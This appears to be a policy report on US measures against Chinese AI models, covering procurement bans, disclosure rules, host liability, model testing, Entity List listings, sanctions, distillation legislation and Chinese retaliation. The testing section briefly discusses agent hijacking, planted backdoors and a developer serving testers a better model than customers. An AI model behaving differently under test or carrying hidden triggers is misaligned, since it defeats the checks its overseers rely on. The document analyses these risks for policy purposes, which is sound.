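A standard clause in federal contracts already bars contractors from providing or using an excluded supplier's product in performing the contract, and requires them to keep checking a government website for new exclusion orders, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. If the government excluded DeepSeek, a software company that sells a payroll tool to the Agriculture Department would have to keep DeepSeek out of that tool, but could still use DeepSeek in a product for restaurants.

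Congress chose a much wider rule for Huawei and ZTE. Since August 2020, federal agencies may not sign a contract with a company that uses Huawei or ZTE equipment as an essential part of any system, even a system unrelated to government work. The same wording applied to AI could force a large company to give up Chinese models everywhere or lose its federal business. The rule would come close to a ban for the biggest employers, but it would not affect most startups, because they have no federal contracts.

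The House Select Committee suggested in April 2025 that agencies and contractors stop buying Chinese models, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China's DeepSeek AI Is a 'Profound Threat'*. The November 2026 report includes a similar proposal. Smalley describes it as a bar on Chinese models in "federal contract work", which sounds like the narrower kind of rule. The chairmen also urge removing the models from federal systems and "High-Risk Critical Infrastructure", according to the headline of their press release, carried by Targeted News Service.

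A rule on critical infrastructure depends on which functions count as sensitive. Suppose a water utility uses Qwen to answer questions about bills, to write software for its pumps and to advise operators when to open a valve. The billing assistant could embarrass the utility but couldn't make the water unsafe, while the valve adviser could do serious harm if an attacker hijacked it. The coding model doesn't control the pumps, but a flaw in the code it writes could let a hacker reach them years later. A rule that covered only the models running in the control room would leave out the coding model.

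In December 2020 the Energy Department tried a restriction of this kind, barring utilities that supply critical defence sites from buying certain Chinese electrical equipment. It revoked the order the following April, after a change of administration. The order affected few companies because it covered only utilities supplying those sites. A rule on AI models could also start with critical sites, but utilities might find it harder to follow, because they can see who made an electrical transformer but may not know which models their software suppliers used to write code.

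The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner group their twelve recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models are in use, sharing threat information and strengthening defences, penalising illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. The report has about five pages on threat information and defences and about one on penalties. Most of the recommendations would still allow companies such as Airbnb to use Qwen.

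### Telling customers which model they are using

*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that officials discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. According to the article, the officials wanted to discourage use of the models without restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. A notice on Airbnb's website that it uses Qwen would probably alarm some guests while telling them very little. They could reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that their messages go to China. Airbnb's statement to Reuters was more informative. The company said that it uses "only a limited number of China-origin models" and runs them only through approved providers based in the United States.

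A useful notice would identify the model and its version, who runs it and where, and whether it can act on a customer's data or only answer questions. A Uyghur organisation choosing a coding tool would have good reason to want this information, given what CrowdStrike found about R1. Cursor's customers would also have learned about Moonshot's base model from Cursor itself. Moolenaar is right that some risks remain when an American company runs the weights itself, but readers can't learn which ones from a notice that gives only the country of origin.

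The plan's two purposes, informing customers and shaming companies, conflict. A notice meant to inform customers should cover American models too, since attackers can hijack those as well, while one meant to shame companies should cover only Chinese models and be as short as possible.

The purpose of a required notice could also matter in court. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a rule requiring meat sellers to label the country where an animal was born, raised and slaughtered. A year later the same court rejected part of a rule on minerals from the wars in the Congo. It held that making companies state on their websites that certain products had not been found "conflict free" violated their freedom of speech. A notice that reads "This assistant runs on Qwen, made by Alibaba" resembles the meat label, while a required warning that the assistant supports a Chinese strategy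 of dependence would resemble the minerals rule. The administration would also need a law that lets it demand the notice.

The House report's "AI bill of materials" has a different audience. It would list the AI models a product is built on, like the lists of software components that some government buyers already request. When researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, a common piece of software, in December 2021, many companies spent weeks working out which of their products contained it. A bank with a list of models could find every tool built on a hijackable model in an afternoon. It also would not have to guess which model Composer 2 or its successors were built on.

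One inaccurate record anywhere in the supply chain can make such a list wrong, and a ban would face the same problem with derived models. Congress could require suppliers to make reasonable inquiries and punish only those who lie, but some Chinese models would then go unreported.

### Making hosts pay for breaches

A 2025 White House plan, since abandoned, would have made companies that host Chinese models liable for breaches. No detailed version of it is public. Liability is appealing because cloud companies now earn money from models that some of them have not evaluated. If they had to pay for the damage, they would test the models first or buy insurance, and an insurer would probably ask for tests too.

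Full liability could also end hosting. Suppose, using invented figures, that a host makes a profit of $1,000 a month from serving the email startup, and a hijacked agent leaks files in a breach that costs $5 million. If the host must pay the whole sum, it makes money on average only if the chance of such a breach is below 1 in 5,000 in any month, and it has no way to know whether the chance is that low. The startup decides whether its agent may send emails without a human check, and that decision affects the damage more than anything the host does.

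GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than the other open-weight models in CAISI's test, but liability for Chinese models alone would give hosts a financial reason to drop it and keep a non-Chinese model that is easier to hijack. A company that runs the weights on its own machines also has no host to sue.

A narrower duty would work better. The host could be responsible for what it controls, such as running the exact version it advertised, keeping customers' data separate and passing on known test results, while the customer would be responsible for the powers it gave its agent. Congress would have to pass a law to let injured customers sue, because a president can't create that right by order.

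### Tests that every model must pass

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all highly capable models, American and Chinese, for risks involving cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. A model that passed could enter the American market whatever its origin. Testing would continue afterwards, and the government could withdraw any model found to have a flaw. The article accuses those who would restrict only Chinese models of using safety as a cover for protectionism.

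Daniel Remler, the former State Department official whose category rule was described earlier, rejects both a ban and inaction in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*. He orders the steps differently, starting with tests to gather evidence, then standards that government and industry can apply, and then restrictions on the Chinese models that fall short. He also wants the United States to "go on offense against China’s AI developers", so a developer would be a target even if its model passed every test. He considers going on offense the most durable way to reduce the risks.

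The two proposals differ over where the danger lies. If it lies in how a model behaves, giving every developer's models the same test is fair and probably sufficient. If it lies in what Beijing can order a developer to do, testing today's model won't reveal it. Both views are partly right, and which one applies depends on how the model reaches users. Testing works well for weights that nobody in China can alter, but poorly for a developer's own API, because the developer could give testers a better version than it gives customers. Volkswagen did something similar for years with diesel cars that ran cleanly only during emissions tests.

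| Risk | What a test could measure | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking | How often known and newly generated attacks succeed | Attacks that someone invents later |
| Insecure code | How often flaws appear for different clients | Triggers that nobody tries |
| Censorship and slant | Answers on chosen subjects in several languages | Subjects and languages the testers leave out |
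| Planted backdoor | Behaviour under triggers that testers can guess | A random string of letters |
| Help with cyberattacks | What the model can do with its safeguards off | What it can do after more training or with better tools |
| Data sent to China | Nothing, since this depends on who runs the servers | The whole risk, unless an inspector checks the service |

Good tests of code are not expensive to run. Testers need about 410 programs from each kind of prompt to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap like the one CrowdStrike found for Tibet (27.2 percent against 19) at the usual standard of statistical significance. CrowdStrike had 250. Running each of its 121 prompts 410 times would produce about 50,000 programs, which would cost about $7,500 at Kimi K3's launch price if each program took 10,000 tokens. Testers would also have to repeat any suspicious result to rule out chance.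 Designing realistic tasks and grading the answers would cost more than running the tests.

A bigger problem with *Regulate, Don't Ban* is its choice of risks. A market test protects people by keeping models that fail it away from American customers. This can reduce harm to those customers from agent hijacking and insecure code, but the article does not clearly include either risk. The test has the same weakness as a ban against cyberattacks and biological weapons, because attackers could still download a model that failed.

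Identical tests would affect open and closed models differently. Anthropic can pass a test of dangerous abilities by putting filters around Claude. Nvidia or Meta can't do this reliably for open weights, because anyone can remove the safeguards. If testers judged models with their safeguards removed, the strongest open-weight models would fail, whatever country they came from. But testers who left the safeguards on would learn little about what a criminal could do. The choice between these methods would probably matter more to American developers than the rule on origin.

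### Who would submit Kimi K3?

An American agency can't make Moonshot hand over a model before the company publishes it. Once the weights are public, anyone can download them, so the agency can test the model without Moonshot's help, as CAISI has already done with several Chinese models. A rule requiring tests before release would therefore have to apply to a Chinese open-weight model before an American company hosts or sells it.

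The host could apply, much as an importer has to show that a foreign car meets American safety rules. One test would cover every host of the same file, so the first company to apply would pay for a test that its competitors could also rely on. A government laboratory could avoid this by testing the most popular models at public expense. Moonshot would still have to cooperate if it wanted to sell access through its own API, because testers would need to check the live service from time to time. It could hardly object on principle, since China requires every developer, foreign or domestic, to submit a model for approval before offering it to the public there.

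Derived models are harder to regulate because further training can remove a model's refusals, so even if Qwen passes a test, a modified version might not. But if every modified version needed its own test, the email startup would have to apply each time it trained on new customer replies. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on AI law, someone who modifies a model counts as its new provider only if the change used more than about a third of the computing that went into the original. That threshold exempts small companies, but it would also exempt nearly everyone who removes safeguards. It might be better to require a new test only when a company offers the modified model to others as a general-purpose product.

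Proposals also differ on who should do the testing. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposes an industry body like the one that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The proposed Great American AI Act would have CAISI manage a network of approved auditors. The second arrangement looks better for this purpose, because an industry body would presumably draw its money and expertise from American labs, which would then be judging their cheapest competitors.

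The administration's voluntary safety review is no help yet, because it apparently excludes open-weight models, including American ones (MacCarthy, 2026, *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*). Little about the programme is public. If MacCarthy is right, the government reviews models that their developers can still switch off more closely before release than models that nobody can recall.

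### A ban without a vote?

In an exchange with the entrepreneur Will Manidis in July 2026, Dean Ball of OpenAI said he was predicting that the government would leave Chinese models legal but make them risky to use. The objection to such a policy is that it would be illegitimate, because vague warnings and official displeasure can have the effect of a ban without a vote in Congress, a published rule or anything a company could challenge.

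*Regulate, Don't Ban* lists measures that officials floated that summer, including warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, and appearances before hostile congressional committees. Suppose a regulator advised banks to be careful with suppliers that use Chinese AI. A bank that pays the email startup $20,000 a month might then ask it to certify that it uses none. The startup saves $16,200 a month by using Kimi K3, which is less than the bank pays, so it would switch models to keep the customer. It would do so even though nobody had found anything wrong with K3 or the startup's product, and it would have no order to appeal. Courts generally review an agency's action only if it has legal consequences, and a letter that advises caution usually has none.

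Warnings have led stores to drop products before. Best Buy, the American electronics chain, stopped selling Kaspersky's antivirus software in September 2017, days before DHS ordered civilian agencies to remove it and almost seven years before the Commerce Department banned its sale. The case also supports the other side, since the Commerce Department eventually decided that the early warnings had been right.

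The law limits how far officials can go in pressuring companies. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously let the National Rifle Association, the gun lobby, sue a New York financial regulator who had urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with it and had allegedly threatened one insurer in private. The Court said officials may try to persuade companies but may not use the threat of punishment to suppress speech they dislike. An American host of Kimi would need to show both a threat and an effect on speech, and most companies that use models for routine work would struggle to show an effect on speech.

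Defenders of warnings reply, with some justification, that buyers can't test every model themselves and that the government knows things they don't. It would be strange for CAISI to find that DeepSeek's agents were easy to hijack and keep quiet because the news might drive away DeepSeek's customers. The government is also entitled to choose its own suppliers, as any company is, and an agency that keeps DeepSeek off its computers doesn't limit which models Airbnb can use.

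That reply applies to a warning that names a model and describes how it was tested. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 meets this standard, and a buyer could cite it in favour of a Chinese model. The reply doesn't apply to general advice to avoid Chinese AI, which a bank's lawyers can neither check nor satisfy. The September advisory falls between the two because its claims are specific but concern distillation rather than user safety.

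Congressional pressure also has benefits and drawbacks. The committees wrote to Anysphere and Airbnb in April, and the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) announced the next stage of the inquiry in July. Legislators need facts before they write laws, and the inquiry produced most of what the public knows about how these companies use Chinese models. But a company that sees three others questioned by Congress may avoid Chinese models to escape the same scrutiny, even without a finding against any model.

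Even formal procurement can lack openness. The DeepSeek order went through a procedure that Congress had approved, but EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) reports that the notice appeared 87 days after the date on the order. A supplier that relied on the Federal Register would not have known in August that the government did not want its product.

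A bill that advanced in Congress in September would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). If it passed, Congress would at least have voted for the official warnings. Companies would still need each warning to name the model, the version and the test.

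## How would sanctions on specific companies work?

The US government can target a single Chinese AI company, but the measures it can use forbid very different things. Putting a company on the Entity List stops Americans from sending it goods, software or technology. Blocking sanctions also stop them from paying it or doing almost any other business with it. Other measures stop Americans from investing in a company, or exclude it from Pentagon contracts or the American market. Hardly any of these measures clearly prohibit running a model that someone has already downloaded.

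### The Entity List

Officials can list a company if they have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments decides by majority vote. Removing a company takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep it on the list. The government doesn't have to invite public comment before listing a company. The notice that listed Zhipu and nine affiliates took effect on 16 January 2025, the day it appeared in the Federal Register (2025).

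Since then, anyone sending those ten companies anything covered by American export rules has needed a licence, which the Commerce Department refuses by default. The rules apply to ordinary laptops and unpublished software as well as advanced chips. They generally don't apply to published software, so Zhipu's engineers can still download American open-weight models. They also don't restrict what Zhipu sends to Americans or what Americans pay for it.

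A listing has no effect until the government publishes it. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that an interagency panel had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other firms, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

### What changed after Zhipu's listing

Zhipu's case shows that Americans can still use downloaded weights from a listed company, although Axios said a listing would cut off American access. Zhipu kept publishing models, and Hugging Face needed no licence to run GLM-5.2 because it sent Zhipu nothing. An American cloud company that hosts the model on its own servers needs no licence either, for the same reason.

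Axios is more accurate about Zhipu's own API. Someone who asks it for a recipe exports nothing that would concern the Commerce Department. But a programmer who pastes an employer's unpublished source code into a request is sending software to a company on the Entity List, which arguably requires a licence. The Commerce Department does not appear to have penalised anyone for this, but a cautious employer's lawyers might still forbid it.

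The Commerce Department has listed Zhipu and, in March 2025, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that publishes open models. One think-tank report states that the United States has sanctioned no Chinese AI developer since 2024, which could be true only if "sanctioned" means Treasury's blocking sanctions.

According to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big*, Zhipu predicted that the listing would not significantly affect its business because it had all the core technology it needed, though it also had every reason to reassure its investors. Still, earlier chip controls had already limited its access to the most advanced hardware, as TechCentral notes, so the listing took away less than it might have. Nobody can know how good GLM-5.3 would have been without the listing, but its hacking results show that Zhipu could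 still compete.

A listing might do more against distillation. In a June 2026 order, the Commerce Department treated access to two of Anthropic's hosted models as an export. If that view is correct, a reseller who sold a listed company access to Claude could be breaking export law as well as Anthropic's terms, which would give American prosecutors a stronger basis to act than a breach of contract. But the order's legal basis is doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog treats the export rules as a "strained fit" for the order and finds that no single body of law directly supports it.

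### Blocking sanctions

To block companies under IEEPA, the president issues an emergency order describing the conduct to punish. The Treasury then names the people and companies that fit the description. It freezes whatever they own in the United States and forbids Americans to deal with them. It also automatically blocks any company in which they hold at least half the shares.

The freeze might affect few assets, since a company like Moonshot probably keeps most of its money outside the United States. The ban on dealings would hurt more. American customers could not pay for Moonshot's API, American investors could not buy its shares, and American cloud companies could not rent it computers. Many foreign banks would probably avoid Moonshot too, to protect their access to dollars.

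It is less clear how sanctions would apply to free model weights. The Treasury defines property broadly enough to include copyrights and contracts, so it could argue that Moonshot has an interest in every copy of Kimi K3. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, suggests that downloading an open model could instead be an exempt transfer of information, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*.

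The closest precedent involves Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency payments come from. The Treasury blocked it in August 2022 but soon explained that Americans could still copy its published code and put it online for others to read. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not block the parts of the program that nobody could change or remove, because they were nobody's property. Weights on an American server are similar in that their developer can't alter them or take them back. But Moonshot still claims ownership of K3 and sets conditions on its use, which gives the Treasury a better argument than it had against Tornado Cash. The Treasury's guidance also dealt with copying and teaching code, which is different from running a model every day in a business.

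### Who could still use Kimi K3?

Under the licence on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page on Hugging Face, a company above the $20 million threshold needs a contract only if it or an affiliate sells other people direct access to language models. The threshold applies to their combined revenue. Companies can use K3 internally or build it into a particular feature of a finished product for free, although very successful products must display the model's name.

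DoorDash could therefore use K3 to review its own code without asking Moonshot, however large DoorDash is. Anysphere, however, would apparently need Moonshot's agreement to build its next coding model on K3, even though it sells a finished product. This is because the licence counts affiliates, and Anysphere's owner, SpaceX, also owns xAI, which sells access to Grok.

Suppose an American cloud company with $50 million in revenue wants to offer K3 to its customers. If Moonshot were on the Entity List, the company could still sign the agreement that K3's licence requires and pay Moonshot. It would need an export licence only to send Moonshot something that export rules cover, such as unpublished software for running the model faster. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, the company could not sign or pay, and it would have to end any existing agreement immediately unless the Treasury allowed time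 to wind it down. Hosting K3 without an agreement would infringe the model's licence and risk scrutiny from the Treasury.

Earlier Kimi models let cloud companies sell access without making any deal with Moonshot. Interconnected sums up the change as "With revenue comes regulability."

A student who downloads K3 for free would notice no difference after a listing. Blocking sanctions might make the official copy hard to find, because Hugging Face would probably have to close Moonshot's account. Hosting the account would be a service to a blocked company. Other people's copies could stay online, but whether the student could lawfully run one would depend on who has an interest in it, which is unsettled.

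| Measure against one developer | Its app or API | Weights run privately | American cloud host | Product built on a derived model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Legal, but sending unpublished code may need a licence | Legal | Legal, including paying the developer | Legal |
| Blocking sanctions | Illegal | Unsettled | Illegal if the host needs a contract; otherwise unsettled | Illegal if the maker pays the developer; otherwise unsettled |
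| ICTS decision | Illegal if the decision covers it | Hard to reach | Illegal if the decision covers hosting | Depends on the wording |
| Pentagon's Section 1260H list | Legal outside certain Pentagon contracts | Same | Same | Same |
| Treasury's investment list | Legal | Legal | Legal | Legal |

### Two lists of military companies

The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" under Section 1260H of the 2021 defence authorisation act. A company qualifies if it operates in the United States and either belongs to the Chinese military or contributes to military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces. The Pentagon added Tencent, the owner of WeChat, in January 2025. *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) reports that Alibaba and Baidu, the search company, have strongly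 rejected the same label.

The label's direct effect is on Pentagon purchasing. Since June 2026 the Pentagon has been barred from signing new contracts with listed companies, and from June 2027 the restriction extends to many products that contain their goods or services. A contractor that builds Qwen into software for the army would have to account for this, but the label doesn't require a company like Airbnb to stop using Qwen.

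The Treasury has a similarly named list, the Non-SDN Chinese Military-Industrial Complex Companies List. It covers companies in China's defence or surveillance technology sectors, and Americans may not buy their publicly traded shares or bonds. A listing would have little effect on DeepSeek, which has no traded shares. It would affect Zhipu and MiniMax more, since both sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and it could be very costly for Alibaba, whose shares also trade in New York. Moonshot would become more vulnerable if it went public, as Interconnected expects it to.

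Either label could also put off foreign investors and universities that American law doesn't bind. But a label needs evidence. In 2021 a federal judge blocked an earlier version of the Pentagon's label for Xiaomi, a phone maker. The Pentagon had relied largely on Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and on an award its founder had received from the Chinese government. The Chinese army's many contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models are stronger evidence, although they don't establish that DeepSeek took part in them.

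### The Kaspersky decision

The Commerce Department's powers over information and communications technology and services (ICTS) come closest to a ban on a single company's products. In June 2024 the department found that Kaspersky met the legal test that also applies to whole categories of technology. Just Security explains that Russian law could compel Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and that antivirus software has privileged access to a customer's computer. The department considered this dangerous regardless of how well the software worked.

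Kaspersky had to stop selling to new American customers in July 2024 and stop updating existing copies at the end of September. Customers could lawfully keep the software, but antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates. Alongside the ban, the Commerce Department put three Kaspersky companies on the Entity List, and the Treasury blocked twelve Kaspersky executives but not the company or its founder, Eugene Kaspersky.

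A similar decision could name Moonshot and forbid Americans to host its models or pass requests to its API. The reasoning behind the Kaspersky decision applies much better to the API, where Moonshot receives customers' data, than to downloaded weights. Cutting off updates would do less damage to K3 than it did to Kaspersky's antivirus software, since an old copy of K3 would still summarise emails as well as before.

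### Trade cases and prosecutions

An American lab could start a case itself at the International Trade Commission under Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930. It would have to show that unfair competition in imported goods was harming an American industry. The commission can then issue an exclusion order, which requires customs officers to stop the offending company's goods at the border. Cases usually take about a year and a half, and the president has 60 days to reject an order.

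It wouldn't matter that the copying happened in China. In 2011 a federal appeals court upheld an order against railway wheels that a Chinese company had made using trade secrets stolen in China. But the same court later limited the commission to physical goods in *ClearCorrect*. Customs might therefore be able to stop a robot containing a copied model, but not the same model downloaded over the internet. The lab would also have to prove that distillation is the kind of unfair competition the law covers, which nobody has tested.

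Prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a particular person broke a particular law, and it is disputed how the laws on trade secrets and unauthorised access apply. They would also have to bring the defendant before an American court, which is unlikely to happen with an engineer in Beijing who collected Claude's answers. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets for the benefit of China, but Ding had worked in California and had copied confidential files.

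An indictment would still make some of the evidence public and make it risky for the accused to travel to countries that extradite people to the United States. It might also work against a reseller of false accounts who lives outside China.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 also provides for sanctions on foreigners who carry out significant theft of American trade secrets. Joe Khawam of the Law Reform Institute argues in Just Security that using it would mostly duplicate other sanctions while forcing the government to prove that a model's answers are trade secrets. That seems right, since the government has no reason to take on the hardest question any of these measures raises when it can use the Entity List without answering it.

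### New subsidiaries and the 50 percent rule

An Entity List notice names companies one by one, so a listed company can set up a new one that isn't on the list. Zhipu did this barely five weeks after it was added, according to the research firm Kharon. It founded a wholly owned subsidiary, Zhejiang Zhipu Xinpian Technology, with 450 million yuan ($63 million) in capital and a licence to develop AI software. Shanghai Biren, a chip designer that the Commerce Department listed in 2023, acquired two new subsidiaries, which still faced no restrictions a year and a half later.

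Kharon doesn't show that any of these subsidiaries passed American technology to its parent. Sellers also can't lawfully supply a listed company through a subsidiary without a licence if they know the goods are for the listed company, but they may be less likely to know this when the buyer is a subsidiary. A subsidiary might also have a better chance of getting a licence approved. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to review licence applications for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to commercial Chinese buyers case by case, whereas a listed company would face a presumption of refusal.

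The department tried to close the gap in September 2025 with its affiliates rule, which extended restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule combined their stakes, so it would cover a firm owned 30 percent by Zhipu and 20 percent by another listed company. It applied for about six weeks before the government suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged it to 10 January 2027. The rule was therefore not in force in early December 2026, so Zhipu's new subsidiary did not automatically share its parent's restrictions.

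Even if the rule were in force, Zhipu could avoid it by keeping 49 percent of a new company and letting a friendly investor hold the rest, or by having its founders own the new company themselves. The Treasury's rule for blocked companies has the same threshold and weakness. Either rule would also make American exporters investigate who owns their Chinese customers, which can be difficult when ownership runs through several layers of companies.

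### Khawam's three-phase plan

Khawam set out the most detailed plan for using these tools in March 2026. He wants to change what the Chinese labs do rather than simply punish them, so he would begin with a mild measure and tell the companies how to avoid the next one. They would have to stop distilling American models, dismantle their networks of false accounts and allow some way of verifying it. His plan has three phases:

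- **Listing.** The Commerce Department would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List with a presumption of refusal, but make an exception for talks on AI safety.
- **Limited sanctions.** The president would declare an emergency over the misappropriation of American AI. American cloud companies could no longer rent the listed labs computers for training, and the Treasury could block individual executives and engineers, as well as the operators of proxy services. The Pentagon and the Treasury would also use their lists of military companies.
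- **Full blocking.** If the labs carried on, the Treasury would block the companies themselves. It could then threaten foreign cloud companies and chip smugglers that kept supplying them.

The president wouldn't strictly need to declare a new emergency, because a 2015 order already allows sanctions for cyber-enabled theft for commercial gain. Khawam prefers a new emergency because it would make clear what the government objects to, and because the 2015 order allows only full blocking. A rule against renting out training computers, for example, would need its own authority.

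The sanctions on individuals and proxy operators are the best part of the plan. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular researchers, so the government may already have names. A blocked engineer could not work for an American company or keep an American bank account, which might matter a good deal to someone with an international career. Proxy operators are an even clearer target, because the government could punish them for selling false accounts without proving that the answers improved any Chinese model. Others would probably replace them, but the replacements would have to find new ways of getting paid.

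American users would notice little during the first two phases, because neither directly bans them from using the models. Full blocking would affect them much more. In Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, Khawam accepts that it would disrupt payments and hosting and raise "hard questions" for companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. He wants the Treasury to allow a wind-down period and issue general licences, which are standing permissions for a whole class of transactions. One such licence could let Americans keep running any weights they had downloaded before a certain date. Without it, Anysphere might be unsure whether it could still legally sell Composer 2.

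The plan's main weakness is that compliance would be hard to verify. By Khawam's own account, the labs' suppliers mix distillation with ordinary traffic and replace banned accounts within hours. If requests from Moonshot's known accounts stopped, the American labs could not easily tell whether Moonshot had given up or found a better reseller. The government could look for other evidence, including intercepted messages, but it would be hard to reward a lab for stopping distillation if nobody could confirm that it had stopped.

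Sanctions on three labs would also do little about the extracted abilities that have already spread. Khawam cites an analysis that found other Chinese developers pick them up from published techniques and open weights. A company that has never opened a Claude account can benefit this way, and there would be no finding of misconduct to justify listing it.

Part of the plan has become less urgent because of the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Khawam warned that a listing would not stop the labs from renting chips in other countries, and the rule addresses this for every company headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide such companies with "significant" computing power. The rule also requires licences for chips going to five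 countries where officials see a risk of diversion, including Thailand, where Kratsios says Moonshot had access to chips. If the rule works, a listing will add less than Khawam expected.

### The bill on model extraction

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would require the government to investigate distillation and name those responsible. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April 2026. In June, Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, proposed adding it to the pending 2027 defence bill. His version, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), would give the Commerce Department 180 days to determine which foreigners had carried out "model extraction attacks" and who had sold them false accounts. The department would report to Congress 30 days later and keep a public list of attackers.

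An extraction attack means using a closed American model without permission to build or improve another model. Use counts as unauthorized if the user got around a geographic restriction, used false credentials or broke terms that forbid training on the model's answers. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and timing of the requests. That would help in a case like MiniMax's, where the evidence is mostly traffic patterns that matched the company's product plans.

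The definition is too broad in one respect. It covers foreigners from any country who carry out such an attack, and breaking the terms of service is enough to qualify. A graduate student in Seoul who trained a small research model on Claude's answers in breach of Anthropic's terms could be put on the same list as MiniMax, although an American student who did the same could not. Officials would presumably ignore the Korean student, but Congress could remove the problem by requiring deception or a minimum scale.

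Outsiders might also learn little from the list beyond a company's name, because the Commerce Department could not publish a lab's confidential evidence without the lab's permission. Khawam still expects the investigation to improve on the current evidence, which he concedes doesn't show how central distillation is to any particular lab. He is probably right, since Congress would receive a report that could include a classified annex.

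The bill would allow, but not require, the president to impose blocking sanctions. Khawam defends this discretion, arguing that a president who can delay a penalty can offer to drop it in return for better conduct. The Entity List provision is stricter because it requires the interagency committee to vote on listing the attackers and their majority-owned affiliates. Huizenga's text requires this vote only for attacks that come after the Commerce Department has finished its first assessment. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would therefore not require a vote, although the president could still impose blocking sanctions on the companies over them.

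This gives the labs a reason to stop, because past conduct alone would not force a vote on them. But the bill requires only a vote, and by June 2026 officials had already approved DeepSeek's listing but the administration had not put it into effect.

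## How might China and other countries respond?

If the United States lists DeepSeek or bans Chinese models, China might retaliate by restricting rare earths, metals used in electric motors, phones and weapons. China refines about 90 percent of the world's supply, and in 2025 it showed that it was willing to restrict them in a trade dispute. It has responded much more mildly to narrower American measures. An American ban wouldn't bind other countries, some of which have built national models on Alibaba's Qwen.

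### What Beijing has said and done

On 27 July 2026, five days after Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, China's commerce ministry promised to take "all necessary measures" to protect the country's interests, according to Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry denied the charge, noting, as Moonshot had, that the American and Chinese releases were close together. It also cited the American startups' letter against a ban. In CSET's translation, the promise applies to "any action that substantially harms the interests of the Chinese side". This wording lets Beijing decide what counts as substantial harm and how to respond.

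American officials tested that promise on 19 October. The order against DeepSeek became public that day, and the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whom a jury had convicted in January. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that one was Ding's startup, another was MiraclePlus, which had given the startup seed money in exchange for a stake, and the other three were linked to MiraclePlus. The State Department's wording closely follows the 2022 law on trade secret theft. Khawam thought that law unsuitable for distillation, but Ding had copied confidential files, so officials didn't have to argue that a model's answers are trade secrets.

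The ministry protested the next day and again promised "necessary measures", without naming any. It also urged Washington to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). China probably would not have asked for more talks if it had been about to retaliate heavily.

Beijing had gone further in August, after a string of American restrictions on other Chinese products and companies. According to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing launches its broadest trade retaliation since Busan truce* (2026), the ministry barred Chinese firms from doing business with seven American companies and organisations, tightened export controls on drones bound for the United States, and stopped Chinese firms from cooperating with American certification bodies. Six of the seven had played a part in sanctions over Xinjiang, the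 Uyghurs' home region. The seventh, an Arizona testing company, had helped with measures by the American communications regulator.

Beijing chose those targets because they had helped Washington enforce its rules. If it applied the same reasoning to AI, it might respond to a sanction on Moonshot by blacklisting Anthropic, which supplied much of the public evidence.

### Minerals and markets

If China retaliated by restricting American companies, AI labs would lose little, because they do little business there. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and OpenAI has blocked access from the country since 2024. Nvidia has more to lose, but *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that Beijing had already discouraged Chinese labs from buying its H200 chips, to steer them towards domestic ones. Companies such as Apple and Tesla, which both make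 and sell products in China, are much more exposed, but closing their factories would also put Chinese employees and suppliers out of work.

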